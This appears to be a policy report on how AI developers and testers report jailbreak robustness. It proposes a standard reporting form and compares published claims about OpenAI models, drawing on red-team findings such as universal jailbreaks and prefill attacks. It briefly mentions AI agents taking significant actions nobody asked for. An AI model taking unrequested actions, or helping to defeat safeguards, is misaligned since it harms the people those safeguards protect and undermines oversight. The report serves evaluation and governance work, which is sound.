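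*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed reporting standard among these proposals, covers a related kind of test, benchmarks of what a model can do in chemistry and biology. It lists 28 criteria, and a reviewer gives a report one point, half a point or nothing on each.

Many of the criteria would work equally well for jailbreak tests. To get full credit, a developer has to identify the version tested and say whether the public got the same one. It has to list the safeguards that were on and describe how hard testers tried to bypass them, for example in hours spent. It has to give the number of test questions and a margin of error, and report how well any automatic judge agreed with human experts or another judge.

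All of this must be in one document. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* would have lost points under this rule for leaving key details to the system card.

STREAM also gives credit for stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer decided this in advance. A developer might commit, for instance, to calling its safeguards inadequate if an expert found a universal jailbreak within 20 hours. This would make it harder to redefine a universal jailbreak after seeing the results.

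McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting their STREAM criteria isn't enough for red-teaming, which needs its own rules. They also note that a report can meet the criteria while describing a badly flawed test. A high STREAM score means only that the report gives readers the information to spot the flaws.

Conley and Chang's proposals address attacks more directly. They want developers to publish attack success rates for single prompts and conversations side by side, and to break them down by the attacker's strategy with every release. The breakdown matters because, within each conversational strategy, attack success rates differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least robust of the 15 models they tested.

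#### Guidance from 2026

Official guidance from 2026 mostly omits jailbreak tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency sought comments until March 31 on a draft about automated benchmarks. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising results beyond their intended scope. Both recommendations would improve robustness claims, but they don't cover how to report human experts' searches for jailbreaks.

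In July, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published advice on evaluations. The advice explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, even automated refusal tests (NAAIMES, 2026).

In October, CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, also contributed to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which includes advice on notifying the government and informing the public. It covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take, but not jailbreaks, where an attacker gives the instructions.

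Industry guidance is closer to the subject. The Frontier Model Forum represents leading developers, and its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) addresses which safeguards are sufficient against offensive hacking. Each developer answers that question for its own product, so two developers could both call their safeguards sufficient based on tests that have nothing in common.

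### What the law requires

Of the main legal texts, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals most directly with safeguards. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Before releasing one of their most advanced models, they send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the safeguards and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The public gets a summary at most, so the code helps regulators more than buyers.

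The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, due to take effect in December 2027, require testing for robustness and cybersecurity. Conley and Chang point out that the rules don't specify whether testers should use single prompts or conversations. A company could presumably choose whichever makes its model look better.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so developers don't have to report on jailbreaks that help with ordinary fraud.

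SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A regulator might apply the ban to a robustness claim that leaves out its scope, but an incomplete claim isn't necessarily misleading.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could check details that developers keep from the public, but buyers couldn't use a clean audit to tell which of two models is harder to jailbreak.

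A developer could fulfil all these duties without publishing an attack success rate for a single access tier. The safety frameworks don't fill this gap, because they are plans. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria, but it examined what each company had committed to do rather than how well its safeguards work. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a common format for the laws' reports on internal use. Those reports also describe safeguards, but for models that developers use inside the company.

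METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a template framework, based mainly on the EU code, with sections on the effectiveness of safeguards and on outside assessors. Developers could provide better information by attaching a standard form to those sections. If California encouraged such a form, it might spread, since Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world.

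### A reporting form

The form below combines these proposals with the parts of a complete claim.

| Field | What the publisher reports | Needed to rank models? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | The exact version, and whether the public got the same one | Yes |
| Safeguards | Every layer that was on, and every layer that was off | Yes |
| Access and settings | Access tier, reasoning level and system prompt | Yes |
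| Harmful requests | Harm domain, number of requests and who chose them | Yes |
| Attack | Static or adaptive, and which models the attackers developed it on | Yes |
| Effort | Tries per request, hours or computing time, and the testers' skill and inside information | Yes |
| Success and judge | The threshold for success, who judged it and how often the judge was wrong | Yes |
| Result | Successes, failed attempts, near misses and a margin of error | Yes |
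| Later patches | What the developer changed after the test, and whether anyone retested it | Yes |
| Other tiers | "Not offered" or "not tested" for each | No |
| Purpose | Which attackers the safeguards should stop, and which result would show that they don't | No |
| Harmless requests | The share refused | No |
| Help unlocked | How capable the model remained after the jailbreak | No |
| Outside check | Who saw the withheld details, and what they confirmed | No |

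A field is essential if changing it could reverse the order of two unchanged models. Prefill reversed the order of Kimi and GLM on weapons requests, and the number of tries reversed the order of the SEAM and TAR defences. A November 2026 UK AISI case study explains how the choice of attack policy can make tests of monitors misleading, which is another reason to describe the attack.

Evaluation reports need to state who chose the requests, because a developer can pick ones that its safeguards handle well. They also need to disclose any patches made since the test, because the result may apply to safeguards that no longer exist.

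The other fields help readers decide what a ranking means for them. They include refusals of harmless requests because a model that refuses everything is hard to misuse but useless to buyers. Publishers could use a severity scale to describe the help a jailbreak unlocks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed one such scale in November.

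Two results with completed forms are comparable only if the essential fields also match, or if any differences put the winner at a disadvantage. Anthropic's July comparison of prompt injection partly met this condition, because it tested Claude without extra safeguards, while the rival models may have had some. The ranking can still be valid despite such a mismatch, but the size of the lead isn't reliable.

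#### Three published claims

The next table applies the essential fields and the field on other tiers to three claims about OpenAI models: Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in its system card, FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A blank cell means the published account doesn't give the information.

| Field | System card: Astra | Leaderboard: GPT-5.6 Sol | Government test: GPT-5.5 |
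|---|---|---|---|
| Model and date | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, week of July 13, 2026 | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 |
| Safeguards | The model alone, without production classifiers | Those on OpenAI's API, not listed | Those in place before the last update, not listed |
| Access and settings | Prompts sent directly to the model | API; one message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups; medium reasoning at first, high in later stages | Included agent tasks over several turns |
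| Harmful requests | Cybersecurity; OpenAI used prompts written to beat its older models | 360 in five domains; mostly written by AI, with experts reviewing half | Cybersecurity; OpenAI supplied the list |
| Attack | Static; developed on earlier GPT models | Static; not tailored to any model | Developed by AISI's experts during the test |
| Effort | | 1,500 variants, tried first on eight requests per domain | Six hours |
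| Success and judge | Any reply that wasn't a refusal; no judge named | Usable help on 75% of a domain's requests; an AI judge that missed 23.6% of successes in a check | Prohibited content for every query on the list; no judge named |
| Result | 8.5% of attacks succeeded (95% interval 5.6% to 11.6%) | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak |
| Later patches | | No universal jailbreak to patch | OpenAI updated the safeguards; AISI couldn't check the final fix |
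| Other tiers | | | |

Timm and colleagues provide by far the fullest entry. Their methods section names the model that wrote the requests (a jailbroken DeepSeek) and the two companies that supplied the expert reviewers. The main thing missing is the list of safeguards, which only OpenAI could supply.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI broke GPT-5.5 in six hours and found universal jailbreaks for Sol in every round, some within hours. Comparing only the headline results, FAR.AI's for Sol and AISI's for GPT-5.5, could make Sol look much more robust, but that large difference disappears when the tester is held constant. Sol may still be somewhat more robust, but these results don't show it.

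Astra's 8.5% can't be compared with the other two results. It is the share of individual prompts that worked against a model without classifiers, while the other two concern reusable jailbreaks against a larger set of safeguards.

AISI's fortyfold comparison of biological safeguards would do worse on the form, because without the models' names even the first cell would be incomplete.

### Keeping dangerous details private

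Developers can reasonably object that detailed reports help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the wording of a jailbreak, but the form doesn't ask for that wording. Publishing the number of hours, the judge's error rate or the list of active layers reveals far less than publishing a working prompt.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes the benchmark's methods and findings but withholds the attack prompts, templates, code and detailed configurations. Outsiders can therefore examine the reasoning but can't repeat the test.

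McCaslin and colleagues recommend a confidential annex for details that matter but are too sensitive to publish. The developer gives the annex to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety, provided they keep the full version for five years.

A confidential annex works only if the outside body publishes a specific statement in its own words. Anthropic's summary of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 would not be enough. A useful statement would confirm each withheld field separately, for instance that the testers worked for 200 hours and found three jailbreaks that fell just short of the threshold.

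Some numbers are dangerous to publish in themselves, such as a very short time to break a named model. If the model is hosted, the publisher can wait until the developer has fixed the problem, then report the original time and the result of a retest. A long delay is harder to justify for an open-weight model, because waiting doesn't protect existing copies and publishing at least warns the businesses that use them.

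### Keeping results up to date

Safeguards can change faster than anyone can test them. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its model and classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A system card can't be updated that quickly, so a developer could fairly complain that an old result describes a product it no longer sells.

Each result should at least carry a date, but a reader in December also needs to know whether July's safeguards are still in place. Developers could give the safeguard stack its own version number and change it with every update, as they do for models. They could also rerun a fixed, private set of attacks after each change to catch accidental damage, such as the weakness that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Experts would still need to search for new jailbreaks, which a fixed set of attacks wouldn't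 find.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that red-teamers keep searching for jailbreaks while the model is available, with a budget for buying them on the black market. In their example, the developer has one month to respond if the risk is heading above its limit. They also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers needed time to finish their projects.

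One month wouldn't be fast enough for an attack that takes a few days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is all over social media.

Outsiders will find some jailbreaks before the developer does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to give external researchers effective ways to report them, before and after release. If developers added confirmed reports to the form, buyers could see whether a good launch result had lasted. But more popular models will attract more reports, so report counts would be a poor way to rank models.

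### Which tiers to test

To test every combination thoroughly, a developer with three access tiers, five harm domains and two reasoning settings would need 30 separate searches. At seven hours each, about what AISI needed for the harder model in its fortyfold comparison, the searches would take 210 expert hours. That is far less than the 1,700 hours Anthropic's red-teamers had already spent on its safeguards by January 2026.

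Cost is therefore a weak excuse for the largest developers. Finding enough experts is a more serious problem, especially since testers who have broken one tier will find the next one easier. A search that finds nothing has no natural end, so the developer has to choose a time limit in advance and report it. Smaller developers may not be able to afford any of this.

Most of the form takes little work to complete once someone has run a test, and untested tiers need only be marked "not tested". McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

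A developer who can test only one tier should usually choose the one that gives customers the most control. If the safeguards are the same, an attacker who can write the system prompt can do everything that an attacker limited to user messages can do. A good search that finds no jailbreak at the higher tier is therefore also evidence that the lower tier is robust, but the reverse isn't true. A jailbreak found at the higher tier might depend on the extra control and not work in the consumer app. Testing one tier is also not enough when products have different safeguards, as OpenAI's do.

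Testing account bans separately takes less work. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling red-teamers when the system would have banned them, letting them continue, and adding a time penalty. The penalty is the time a second team takes to get a new account, which needs to be measured only once for each system of identity checks. But the second team can't break the law, so experts have to guess how much faster a criminal with stolen identities would be.

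### When developers prepare for the test

The fairest way to compare models is to run the same attacks on all of them, but a shared test set loses its value once developers train against it.

Testers can keep their prompts secret. When AISI was new, techUK (2024) reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. NIST has started an evaluation programme that uses test data models haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme will begin with models that process images as well as text. A similar programme for jailbreaks would be a big improvement on each developer choosing its own prompts.

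Secrecy makes errors harder to find, though. If an institute's judge wrongly failed replies that steer users towards something harmless, as OpenAI's judge did with Claude's replies in 2025, outsiders might never notice. Publishing a few harmless examples and the judge's error rates would help them spot such mistakes.

Using a secret test may also expose it. To test a closed model, testers normally have to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to read them. Contracts can forbid training on the prompts, but outsiders can't easily check whether developers comply. Testers can reduce the problem by writing new prompts for each round and running them on all the models at about the same time, before any developer can react. They would also have to retest older models on them, since scores on different prompts aren't comparable.

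Another safeguard is to publish half of the attacks and keep the other half private. If a model does much better on the public half, its developer has probably trained on those attacks. This check can miss moderate cheating. With 200 attacks in each half and attack success rates of around 10%, chance alone could produce a gap of about six percentage points. A developer that halved its model's published rate from 10% to 5% by training on the public attacks might therefore escape notice.
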